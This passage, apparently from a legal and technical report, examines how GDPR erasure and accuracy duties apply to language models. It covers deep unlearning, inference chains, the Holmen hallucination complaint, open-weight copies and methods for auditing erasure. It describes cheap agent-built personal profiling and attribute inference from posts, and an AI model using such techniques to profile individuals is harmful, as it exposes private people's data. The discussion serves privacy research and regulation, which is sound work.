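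By analogy, Markova could argue that her night shifts are data about an alleged offence, because they reveal the charge when combined with the newsletter. But both judgments concerned sensitive data such as health and sexual orientation, which the GDPR regulates separately from data about offences. They also decided which rules apply to processing information that reveals such data, and neither held that a successful erasure request covers every fact from which someone could deduce the erased one.

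### How many facts would have to go

Computer scientists call the more demanding goal deep unlearning. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define it with a set K of facts that the model holds and a set R of rules that connect them. If U is the set of facts the model forgets, it has deeply unlearned a target fact k when:

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Here K \ U is what remains, and Ω is everything that follows from it under the rules, including the remaining facts themselves.

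To test this, they invented a family network of 100 people, with 400 relationships, 300 facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and 48 rules. One rule is that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. They taught the facts to four language models and tried to make each model forget 55 relationships, one at a time.

Blocking the deduction of one relationship could require the model to forget more than ten other facts. The researchers tested four unlearning methods. They measured how much each method removed of a set of facts sufficient to block the deduction, and how many of the remaining facts survived. No method averaged 80% on both measures. In the best case, gradient ascent kept 77% of the other facts when it removed at least 80% of a sufficient set.

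Family trees are a particularly hard case because almost every relationship follows from several others. Markova's charge can probably be inferred from fewer facts. The models were also small, and the larger of them did better.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested two newer, larger models on facts about Harry Potter characters. They chose the 100 facts that the model could reach through the most chains of other facts, then compared three approaches. The first made the model unlearn only the target facts. The second also made it unlearn every supporting fact the researchers had found. The third made it unlearn the target facts and a minimum cut, which is the smallest set of supporting facts that breaks every chain they had found, since a chain fails if any one of its facts is missing.

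These are the results for NPO with a retain term, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Facts unlearned | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

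Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma weakened the chains almost completely, but it also changed about 80% of the model's answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut did much less damage. On Qwen it weakened the chains nearly as much as full removal, while on Gemma it left many chains usable. The chain score measures the model's confidence in the facts along a chain, so it does not show whether the model would draw the conclusion.

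The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for weakened chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A company with thousands of erasure requests would have a much bigger problem.

A minimum cut also depends on the weight given to each fact. Wang and colleagues use the model's confidence in a fact as the weight for removing it. Suppose the model could identify the night nurse as Markova from three separate facts about her. A cut could remove either those three facts or just the theft case, and the algorithm would probably choose the theft case because it is only one fact. But the public has an interest in that case. A regulator would have to set the weights differently, and might well prefer to remove all three facts about Markova if she agreed.

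### Whether a model makes the deduction

A model that knows both facts may still fail to combine them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as when the director of *Jaws* was born, after checking that the models knew each fact separately. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Three large open models combined two remembered facts 37% to 64% of the time, and four facts at most 12% of the time. When the researchers put the two facts in the prompt, using invented names, the models combined them every time.

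Smaller models are worse at combining two remembered facts without written reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that this ability barely emerged in models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens.

A chatbot that answers immediately might therefore fail to connect Markova with the charge. But many chatbots now write out their reasoning first, which puts remembered facts into text that the model can work from. Retrieval has the same effect if the software fetches both the staff magazine and the union newsletter. A company that tests for deductions with reasoning and retrieval switched off could miss leaks that its customers will see.

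Models can also infer facts during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on distances between a place called "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. No document identified the place, but the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing out any reasoning.

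This is a problem even for retraining, because a developer could remove every report that names Markova and still leave enough hints for the new model to learn the charge. The risk for her is probably small, though, because a few old articles about a nurse give a model much less evidence than the researchers did. They supplied about 5,000 examples for each city and still found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex patterns.

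### Guessing facts from ordinary text

Models can also infer personal facts from text that a user supplies or software finds online. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested whether models could guess attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' posts. The best model, GPT-4, guessed correctly up to 85% of the time.

A model can infer personal facts about a writer from a few passing remarks. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a post whose writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction, mentions the price of a bra and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these details, a model can infer that the writer is a woman of about 45 to 50 in Melbourne, a city known for hook turns.

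Chen and colleagues also built an agent that starts with someone's name and affiliation, searches the web and assembles a profile. More than 90% of the facts in its profiles were correct, and each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. Even if unlearning removed everything about Markova from the model's weights, an agent like this could still find the newsletter and the magazine on the web and work out the charge against her.

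Researchers have paid this problem fairly little attention. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that only 5.8% of the published work it reviewed dealt with inferring attributes indirectly.

### Where the duty should stop

An erasure duty could cover only statements of the charge, also cover deductions that take one step, or extend to anything that someone is reasonably likely to infer. In Markova's case, the three rules would give these results:

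| Information | Statements only | One-step deductions | Anything reasonably likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prosecutors charged Elena Markova with theft", in any wording | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The theft case and her night shifts, together in one answer | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Her night shifts alone | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if people are likely to find the newsletter |

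The narrowest rule is the easiest to apply, because the company knows which statement to look for. But a recruiter could still read in the chatbot's answer that prosecutors charged the ward's only night nurse and, in the next sentence, that Markova was that nurse. Any reader would conclude that Markova was charged.

The broadest rule has some support in the GDPR's test of "means reasonably likely to be used". *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) applies that test to the contents of a model. On this view, a fact about an identifiable person counts as personal data if the model has learned it well enough for someone to recover it by such means.

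A rule covering every likely inference would require the company to erase more innocent facts each time AI improved. Connecting a staff magazine with a union newsletter used to take a patient investigator, but an agent can now do it for a few dollars. The company would also have to research Markova's life to find out which facts might give her away, and so would collect more data about her than it had before.

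A regulator could reasonably apply different rules to the chatbot's answers and the model's weights. For answers, the one-step rule fits the order sketched for Markova, which covers anything that would lead an ordinary reader to understand that the authorities charged her. The chatbot should not state that conclusion or give a user the two facts together. It could still discuss the theft case with one user and Markova's career with another.

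The company could check draft answers with a second model. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of privacy leaks from AI assistants, gives a model only the assistant's outgoing message and asks for up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. The company could similarly ask the second model what a draft answer suggests about Markova. If the guesses included a criminal charge, the company would know that the answer revealed too much.

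The duty to erase information from the model's weights should normally cover only the charge itself, in whatever wording or language the model learned it. Erasing more would damage the model's knowledge of other people and events to prevent a deduction that an answer filter could usually stop. But information about Markova's night shifts is also her personal data, so she can ask separately for its erasure, and the regulator could weigh that request on its merits.

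### Facts that no source stated

In 2013, German judges considered an association that a search engine had produced itself. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud". He said he had nothing to do with either and that no search result linked him to them. Google's suggestions came from what other users had searched for.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions were Google's own content and that users could read them as implying a real connection. If that connection was false, the suggestions violated the businessman's rights. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it had to act once someone reported a violation. The ruling fits chatbots well because their operators can't blame a publisher for an accusation no publisher made.

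A chatbot can also invent serious crimes and attribute them to a real person. According to Fortune (2025), when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence.

Holmen committed no crimes, so the training data probably contained no report of any. If a model has learned little about a person and nobody has trained it to indicate this, it may invent details that often appear in similar texts. If the model has learned that prosecutors charged Markova but not that they dropped the case, it may likewise add a conviction, because many reports of charges end with one.

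Machine unlearning has no obvious way to fix this. If no document contains the false claim, the forget set is empty, and the original model already meets the definition of exact unlearning. Removing true pages about Holmen would leave the model with even less information about him. Removing reports about real child murders would erase other people's cases, and the model could still invent a different crime for him.

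Some invented facts have a recognisable origin. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a court reporter whom a chatbot described as a criminal because it confused him with the people in his articles. Deleting those articles might weaken the false association, but they could all be accurate, because the error is in how the model combined them.

Grasshoff and colleagues point out that the company has to examine the model itself to find out what it produces about someone, because the training data cannot show this. They add that a company can rectify a fact by combining unlearning with further training on the correct information. For a private person like Holmen, it could train the model to respond that it has no reliable information. A filter could block the murder story, but it would have to cover false accusations in general, because the model might next produce a false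 claim that he committed fraud.

The law's accuracy principle applies to false statements that a model invents about a person, even though nobody recorded them, and the EDPB's 2024 opinion expressly counts inaccurate information from a model as personal data. A company might reply that its chatbot is only meant to write plausible text and that it warns users about mistakes. *Nowak* partly supports this argument, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. For example, a wrong exam answer is not inaccurate data, since it correctly shows what the candidate did not know.

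But the judges in *Nowak* also gave an example of real inaccuracy, a mix-up that attributes one candidate's answers to another. The court reporter's case seems to closely resemble this. A company that offers its chatbot as a way to find things out can hardly argue that a false murder conviction serves that purpose. Holmen may also find it easier to prove the error than the investment managers in *TU and RE* did, since he can show that his sons are alive.

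The accuracy principle requires a company to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data, but not to guarantee that its model never invents anything. A company that did nothing after Holmen's complaint would be in breach. If it retrained its model and tested it with varied questions, it would have a good defence for any rare error that remained.

### Italy's order and the pending complaints

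In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions. One required OpenAI to let people have inaccurate data about them in ChatGPT's answers corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI introduced an erasure request and said it could not yet correct such errors.

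Erasure is an odd fallback for a fact that was never stored as an entry, and in practice it tends to mean blocking. According to heise online, ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong, and when the person asked OpenAI to correct it, the company said it could not, but could block certain prompts. This refusal led noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, to file a complaint in 2024.

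The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but not for inaccurate answers. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the alleged violations as failing to report a data breach, training without an established legal basis, unclear privacy information, missing age checks, and not carrying out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

The court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still running. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then, but the court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. According to PPC Land (2026), the court based its ruling almost entirely on this procedural point, so the ruling gives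 no guidance on what a company must do about an invented fact.

Holmen's case raises that question. In March 2025 he complained to Norway's data protection authority through noyb, relying on the accuracy principle (noyb, 2025). He asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. The Irish authority now leads this case too. According to noyb, the complaint was still pending 20 months after he filed it, and the last recorded update was in June 2025.

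By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer produced the murder story. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. If so, the answers improved because the software now retrieves pages about Holmen, and the same model might still generate a false claim that he committed a crime when it answers without a search.

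## Copies, successor models and openly released weights

Suppose the chatbot company deletes the newspaper reports about Elena Markova from its training files, retrains its model without them and stops retrieving them. The theft charge can still appear in a chatbot's answers, because other people may have copies of the old model, and the company's software may collect the reports again from the newspapers' websites, where they remain.

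### Telling others about an erasure

Two provisions of the GDPR require a controller to tell others about an erasure. Under Article 19, a controller that has disclosed the data to particular recipients, such as business customers, must notify each of them unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made the data public must take "reasonable steps, including technical measures" to tell other controllers that the person wants them to erase their links to the data and copies of it. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

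Both provisions require only a message, and a company that receives one must decide for itself whether it has to erase the data. It may have a reason to keep them that the sender lacked. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities, so a hobbyist who runs downloaded weights at home could lawfully ignore the message.

The EDPB explains that Article 17(2) places more responsibility on whoever first published the data, so that people do not have to pursue every copy themselves. For instance, if someone withdraws consent to a web page, its publisher should tell the search engines that indexed it. But a search engine that delists a page has no duty to tell the publisher.

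### Google's notices to website owners

When Google delisted a page from a site whose operator subscribed to its Search Console service, it sent the operator the page's address and said that someone had asked for the removal. Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, examined this practice in *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2020).

The notices did not name anyone, but the authority showed that an operator could easily identify the person who had complained. The operator could search Google for each name on the page and see whose results omitted the page. The operator could then republish the article at a new address, which the delisting did not cover.

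In one complaint, Google had delisted a newspaper report of alleged crimes, but the same text later appeared in its results from another address on the newspaper's site. The authority held that the original request did not cover the new address, because that address did not exist when the request was made. But it criticised Google for leaving people to watch for such reappearances themselves.

The authority fined Google 75 million kronor. Of this, 50 million was for its notices to publishers and for a request form that mentioned the notices in a way likely to discourage people from applying. The other 25 million was for failing to delist two pages properly. Google argued that Article 17(2) required the notices and that they might lead publishers to delete the articles. The authority disagreed and ordered Google to send a notice only if the applicant asked for one.

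A Stockholm court upheld this part of the decision. Google had also said that publishers could use the notices to challenge mistaken delistings. According to Edvardsen's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*, the judges found this hard to understand, since Google sent the notices only after removing the result. MLex's *Google's Swedish GDPR fine becomes final after appeal fails at top court* (2022) reports that the fine became final at 50 million kronor in December 2022.

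By the same reasoning, the chatbot company should not tell the newspapers that it has erased Markova's charge. Companies that received its weights are different, because they got her data from it and may need to replace their copies. But a notice that named her would draw thousands of strangers' attention to the charge. The company could instead announce that a corrected version is available, without saying whom the correction concerns. It could also combine many erasures with routine improvements, which would make it harder for someone with both versions to work out what it removed.

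### Russmedia and the duty to prevent copying

The Swedish case limited what a company may tell others about an erasure. A later judgment, about the Romanian marketplace Russmedia, requires a company to guard against copying. Russmedia carried a fake advertisement that presented a real woman as offering sexual services, and removed it within an hour of her request. By then other websites had copied it, and she apparently could not get them to delete it.

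In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), the CJEU relied on Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security measures appropriate to the risk. It held that a marketplace must take such measures to prevent others from copying advertisements that contain sensitive data and unlawfully publishing them elsewhere. In particular, the marketplace must consider all available technology for blocking copies. The court reasoned that once a person loses control of data online, the right to erasure may have no practical effect.

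The existence of copies does not prove that the marketplace breached this duty, and the marketplace may present evidence of what it did. The judges left the Romanian court to decide whether Russmedia had done enough. They assumed that the other sites had copied the advertisement without permission. If Russmedia had supplied the advertisement to them under contract, Russmedia would in principle have been the sole controller for that transfer.

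A developer that publishes a model's weights invites people to download them, so it is more like a company that supplies data to partners than a victim of copying. If the weights contain personal data, the developer is responsible for the disclosure. The ruling on copying concerns sensitive data, so it does not directly cover Markova's charge. But Article 32 applies to all personal data, and she could argue that an accusation of theft also creates a serious risk.

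### Models in the dark

Grasshoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for derived models that nobody can adequately trace. Each organisation in a supply chain usually knows only those it deals with directly. If Markova complains to a recruitment firm that has adapted someone else's model, the firm can correct its own version, but the original model and other customers' versions will still contain the charge. Complaining to the original developer instead would leave the charge in the recruitment firm's version.

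Developers make new models from old ones in several ways. Fine-tuning trains the existing weights a little further, so the new model may keep the charge. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and the merged model may keep the charge if any of them contained it. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, and the student can learn the charge if those outputs reveal it.

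Distillation can also help with erasure. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers made models unlearn Korean or some kinds of arithmetic, but the models quickly relearned these skills when trained further. When the researchers distilled an unlearned model into a student model with random starting weights, the student relearned them much more slowly. A company could use this method to make an erasure last longer, though a fact about one nurse may behave differently from a whole language.

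Many models have a large number of descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 146 descendants across five generations. If the maintainers of 95% of them replaced the weights after an erasure, about seven models would still have the old ones.

Some descendants of a model are easy to find. Hugging Face has a tag that records a model's parent, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) used it to count derivatives. A developer could use the same tag to identify the makers of derivatives and contact them, but models that companies keep on their own servers would not show up.

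Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three ways of distributing a model, each with different duties after an erasure:

| How the company distributes the model | Duty to tell others | Practical step |
|---|---|---|
| As a service on its own servers | None, because nobody else has the weights | Replace the model |
| To selected customers | Article 19 | Send them the updated version |
| As a public download | Article 17(2) | Publish a corrected version and announce it |

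Informing everyone who has downloaded a popular public model may be nearly impossible. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. The duty to inform others after a public release also covers only erasure. If Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked a developer to correct the false murder story about him instead of erasing it, Article 17(2) would not require the developer to tell other controllers.

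Grasshoff and colleagues suggest giving published models an update mechanism like those in other software. This would reach users whom the developer cannot identify, but a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so updating a million copies would mean sending 16 million gigabytes. Users could also switch the mechanism off. Grasshoff and colleagues add that updating the original may not remove the data from every model derived from it, especially one that combines several models. A downstream company could sometimes carry out the erasure more effectively, particularly if the original developer lacks the resources. They propose standard procedures for deciding who should do it.

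A customer's fine-tuning can undo approximate unlearning, so a corrected model may not stay corrected. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents an unlearning method designed to withstand this. The researchers used only maths problems to make the unlearning more stable, but it also held up better than negative preference optimisation (NPO), another unlearning method, when they fine-tuned the model on other tasks. A developer that expects customers to adapt its model should test whether an erasure survives fine-tuning before sending out the new weights.

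### What the publisher of open weights can still do

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, remove the old one from its download page and ask users to switch. CNIL recommends encouraging recipients to delete or replace earlier versions, and says a provider should, if necessary, require customers by contract to use only a regularly updated version.

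A licence could also require users to pass erasures on to anyone they share the model with. CNIL recommends such a term for training datasets, and it would suit weights too. The term would give the developer grounds to act against a company that knowingly kept using the old version. But Markova could not normally enforce a contract between two other parties, and the developer may never find out about a breach.

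Filters are a poor solution for open weights. CNIL wants model providers to give the companies that deploy their models the means to filter outputs. If the filter needs a list of people and facts to suppress, publishing that list with the weights would reveal Markova's charge to everyone who downloads them. An open model therefore needs general filtering rules that identify no one, or changes to the weights.

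Companies that deploy a model also have duties. The EDPB's 2024 opinion says that a company deploying another organisation's model should check whether the developer unlawfully processed personal data to create it. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, and be more thorough where deployment poses greater risks. If a regulator published a finding that a developer had unlawfully trained on reports like Markova's, a hospital using the model could not ignore it. These checks help where the developer does not know who its users are.

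Protection is most effective before release. CNIL asks developers to prioritise anonymising the training data or, failing that, making sure the finished model is anonymous. A developer could replace the names of private individuals in crime reports with pseudonyms before training. The software used to do this would make mistakes, and the model would contain less information about some cases, but it could still look up the original reports if it had a search function. Replacing the names would protect Markova even if she did not know that the model existed.

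One objection to stricter rules for open weights is that they would favour large companies that keep their models private. Open weights also let researchers measure memorisation without relying on the developer's account. These are good reasons not to prohibit publication. But developers cannot recall weights they have published, whereas a company can still correct a model it runs privately, so it is fair to expect more filtering before weights are released. Once a developer has filtered the data, published a correction and told the users it could reach, it would be unreasonable to hold that developer responsible for every old copy.

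### How the charge returns through training and search

The charge can return in the company's next model even if nobody has kept the old weights, because delisting leaves the newspaper reports online and the next crawl may collect them. A list of addresses to skip would miss an article that had moved, as the Swedish case shows, so the company also needs to compare the text of new pages with the reports it has already removed.

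Some companies keep updating the same model instead of starting each version from random weights. Leaving the reports out of the new training data is then not enough, because each version inherits what the previous one learned. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that an erasure request about one version therefore affects all later ones.

A chatbot can repeat the charge without any retraining if it retrieves the reports from the web. Suppose Google has delisted the reports from searches for Markova's name. They may still appear when the chatbot uses Google to search for "nurse Lyon theft 2013". The company therefore has to check the pages its chatbot retrieves, even if Google has honoured her request.

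Markova may also need to approach someone other than the chatbot company. CNIL says that whoever adds a document collection to a chatbot system, whether the supplier or a third party, must handle requests about that collection. If a hospital connected the chatbot to its own archive of press cuttings, she would have to ask the hospital to remove the reports.

### The record the company has to keep

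Search law gives only partial support for a duty that continues over time. The Swedish authority and Canada's Privacy Commissioner both treated pages outside the original request as needing a new one. This works when a person can search for their name and see which page has appeared, but Markova cannot see what a company is collecting for its next model. Her request also concerns the charge itself, wherever the company finds it, so she should not have to repeat it for every new web address or model.

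To honour the request, the company has to remember what it must not use. Article 17(3) should allow it to keep a small record for this purpose, because one of its exceptions covers processing that is necessary for a legal obligation. For Markova, the record could contain:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Known spellings of her name, and enough about her work to distinguish her from others | Recognising her without affecting the dentist who shares her name |
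| A short description of the charge | Checking answers and retrieved pages |
| Addresses and digital fingerprints of the known reports | Keeping them out of later training data |
| Affected model versions and their recipients | Replacing old copies |
| The scope of the erasure and any review date | Applying it correctly and ending it when necessary |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same code, so the company can recognise a report without keeping it. Because editing an article changes its code, the company should take fingerprints of many short passages. But the company cannot replace the description of the charge with a code, because a filter for meaning needs the text itself.

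The company should keep the record separate from its other data and give access only to the staff and software that carry out erasures. CNIL says that when a person supplies extra information to help a company identify them, the company may use it only to handle their rights requests. The company must not use Markova's record for training or advertising, or to answer questions about her.

The company should also record requests it refuses because retraining or unlearning would be too expensive, since it may have to reconsider them when the technology improves.

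The company should keep Markova's record for as long as it uses models that may have learned the charge, or collects pages from which a new model could learn it. It should stop keeping the record earlier if she withdraws her request, or if a regulator decides that the public now needs the information.

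## How compliance could be verified

If Google tells Elena Markova that it has delisted the newspaper reports, she can search for her name to see whether they are gone, and a friend in Berlin can repeat the search there. If a chatbot company tells her that it has erased the theft charge, she has no simple way to check. The chatbot's wording is partly random, so an answer may leave out the charge by chance. Even if the chatbot never mentions the charge, the company may only have added a filter that blocks it, while the model's weights still contain it.

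### How much a clean answer proves

Suppose the chatbot reveals the charge in a fraction p of its answers. The probability that n independent answers all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean answers, an auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any leak rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Clean answers, with no leaks | Highest leak rate the auditor cannot rule out |
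|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 120,000 | 0.0025% |

One clean answer is therefore compatible with a chatbot that reveals the charge 19 times out of 20. Even if Markova asked a hundred times and got only clean answers, she could not exclude a leak rate of almost 3%. A leak is much easier to interpret, because if the chatbot states the charge even once in reply to an open question, with retrieval switched off, that is good evidence that something is wrong.

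An audit for her might use the EU's 24 official languages, five spellings of her name and ten wordings of the question, and ask the model each combination 100 times in new conversations. That makes 24 × 5 × 10 × 100 = 120,000 questions. If no answer reveals the charge, the leak rate across the whole set is probably below 1 in 40,000. At 300 tokens an answer and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the audit would cost about $360.

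But 1 in 40,000 is an average over 1,200 combinations, and the auditor tried each only 100 times. If the chatbot leaks 3% of the time in reply to one wording in Latvian with the Cyrillic spelling, and never otherwise, the audit has about a 5% chance of missing it. Lowering the upper limit on the leak rate to 0.1% for every combination would take 3.6 million questions. It makes more sense to add questions where harm is likely, such as the wordings an employer in Lyon would use. Adding Russian, which is not an official EU language, would take another 5,000 questions.

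The company must also fix the number of questions in advance and report every audit it runs. A chatbot with a leak rate of 1 in 40,000 passes this audit about 5% of the time, so a company that repeated the audit 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one clean result to show the regulator. One leak need not mean failure. One leak in 120,000 answers puts the upper limit on the leak rate at about 1 in 25,000, which the regulator can compare with the maximum rate in its order.

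A second model has to grade the 120,000 answers because there are too many for people to read. If the grader misses a tenth of the leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate rises from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 36,000. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless answers, a person has to read about 600 of them. Only the grader needs to be given the charge, and the questions should be open and never mention theft.

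These tests examine the chatbot as users encounter it, with the filter on. To learn about the weights, the auditor has to question the model with the filter and retrieval switched off. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can also calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular sentence about Markova, even one that would appear once in a million answers. But there are too many possible sentences to check them all.

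### Was the report in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a text was in the model's training data, rather than testing the model's answers. Markova could give an auditor the newspaper reports, and the auditor would estimate whether the model had been trained on them. The simplest version relies on a model's tendency to predict text from its training data better than new text. The auditor measures the probability the model assigns to a report and counts the report as training data if that probability is above a threshold. However, some texts are easy to predict even if the model was never trained on them, and a short, formulaic court report is probably one of them.

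Researchers often score such tests by their AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Some early tests scored around 0.8, but the comparison was often unfair. One widely used collection took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as outside texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple program identified 94.7% of the training texts and wrongly flagged 5% of the outside texts without consulting a language model, because it had learned to recognise the articles' dates from their words.

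A fairer comparison used models whose developers had published the order of the training data. For a version of each model saved partway through training, it compared texts already used to train it with texts that came later in the shuffled order. On the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, none of the six published tests did significantly better than guessing. When set to wrongly flag 1% of outside texts, the tests found between 0.6% and 1.6% of the training texts for the largest of these models, compared with 1% for picking texts at random.

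Stronger tests exist, but they need a lot of computing power. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models to test the method's limits in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. For each model under test, they trained 128 others on different samples of the data, so that any given text was in some samples but not others and they could see how much difference it made. With the usual single pass over the training data, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model, with a billion weights, it was only 0.553.

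In a smaller model, the membership test's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when training made two passes over half as much data. Reposts of an article might therefore make it easier to detect. But Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be detected and how easily it could be extracted, so a membership test might miss a report that the chatbot readily repeats, or detect one that it never repeats.

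The method works better on models that a company has fine-tuned on a small collection of its own texts. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its test. On one dataset, the test identified 19.8% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If a hospital had fine-tuned a model on its staff files, such a test could give Markova real evidence that hers was among them. It would still miss about four files out of five, so a negative result would not show that hers had been left out.

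### Planted test records

A developer can avoid some of these problems by planting test records, known as canaries, in the training data. For example, it might invent 1,000 people and give each a random six-digit staff number. If the trained model gives the right number when prompted with a name, it must have learned that number, since a guess would be right once in a million attempts. The developer then applies its erasure method to the planted records and tests the model again. If the model no longer produces any of the 1,000 numbers, the method probably fails on fewer than 0.3% of records of that kind.

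Unlike a planted record, Markova's charge appears in several articles, in different words and perhaps in more than one language, and the developer may not know about all of them. Grasshoff and colleagues add that the results of such audits depend heavily on the design of the planted records and of the questions. An error rate measured on planted records is therefore hard to apply to a real person. Only the developer can plant the records, so a recruitment firm that runs somebody else's model cannot use this method for data the model has already learned.

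### Comparison with a retrained model

Under the strict definition of unlearning, a model should be compared with one trained without the reports. Yoon and colleagues point out that many evaluations omit this comparison and only count how often a model fails to give the expected answer. TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, includes a retrained model and tests whether the two models' probabilities differ, but several later papers have used its questions without that comparison. RWKU, a benchmark that uses real-world knowledge, has no retrained model. A company that reports a good benchmark score may therefore have shown only that its model doesn't give the expected answers.

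Nobody can tell what a good score is without comparing the unlearned model to one trained without the reports. Suppose the model trained without them gives "theft" a probability of 0.1 after "In 2013 prosecutors in Lyon charged Elena Markova with", the same as for an invented name. An unlearned model that also gives 0.1 has reached the target. One that gives 0.0001 would do better on a test that counts failures to answer, but it is further from the model trained without the reports.

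This comparison requires a retrained model. For a large chatbot, training one costs as much as the remedy the company was trying to avoid, and a company that has one could put it into service. The method is more useful for small models, on which researchers can test whether an erasure technique is reliable. For a large model, an auditor can compare the output for Markova's name with the output for invented names. This is a rough substitute, because the invented nurses have no careers that the training data could have covered.

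### Slight further training

Another test is to train the model a little more on material that doesn't contain the charge, then ask the questions again. If the charge reappears in the answers, it was probably still in the weights. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which unlearning cut a model's score on a biology test from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training the model on five examples from outside the material it was supposed to forget raised the score to 62.4%.

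They consider existing evaluations of unlearning inconclusive, partly because a test can itself supply the answers. One published test placed an optimised passage of 100 tokens before each question. By their rough estimate, this passage could carry about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the 1,430 or so bits in the correct answers the model then gave. In Markova's case, a very small hint would be enough, because choosing between theft, fraud, assault and arson takes only two bits.

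The question format also affects the score. With such a passage in place, a model scored 53.9% when testers took the answer letter with the highest probability as its answer, but 26.3% when they checked the answer it wrote out. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers disclose how much information a test may add and report results for several formats. They would count a positive result in one demanding memorisation test as a failure, but treat a negative result as inconclusive.

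An auditor could use a control to check whether the model remembered the accusation or learned it from the extra training. The auditor would give the same training to a model of similar size that never learned of the accusation, or ask the same questions about invented nurses. If the accusation is repeated only for Markova, the extra training is unlikely to have supplied it. The test requires changing the model's weights, so the auditor needs either the company's cooperation or a downloaded copy.

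### Training logs and exact replay

A company can also show compliance through records of what it did, rather than tests of the model. The most basic records are lists of the files used to train each version of the model. With these, a regulator can check whether the newspaper reports were in the latest training run and search the other files for reposts.

A more ambitious record allows someone to repeat the training exactly. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) describes a system that logs which texts were in each small batch, along with the random seed, learning rate and other settings used. To remove some texts, the company returns to weights it saved before the first of them appeared and repeats the training from there, with a blank in place of each deleted text. Abdullah X tested the system by running the same procedure separately and comparing the results. For a Pythia model,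 all 2,775,208,960 weights matched exactly after the removal of a random 5% of the texts in a logged stretch of further training.

This is unusually clear evidence for an auditor, because two sets of weights are either identical or they aren't. But the company must have kept the log from the start, so the method cannot help with a model that already exists. An exact match also requires the same hardware and software. Each experiment used one graphics processor, while training a large chatbot takes thousands, which makes an exact repeat much harder.

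Replay also saves little when the unwanted texts are scattered. If k texts lie at random points in the training run, the first appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through, and the company has to repeat everything from there. With ten reports and reposts about Markova, the company would repeat about 91% of the run on average.

### Why the weights alone cannot settle it

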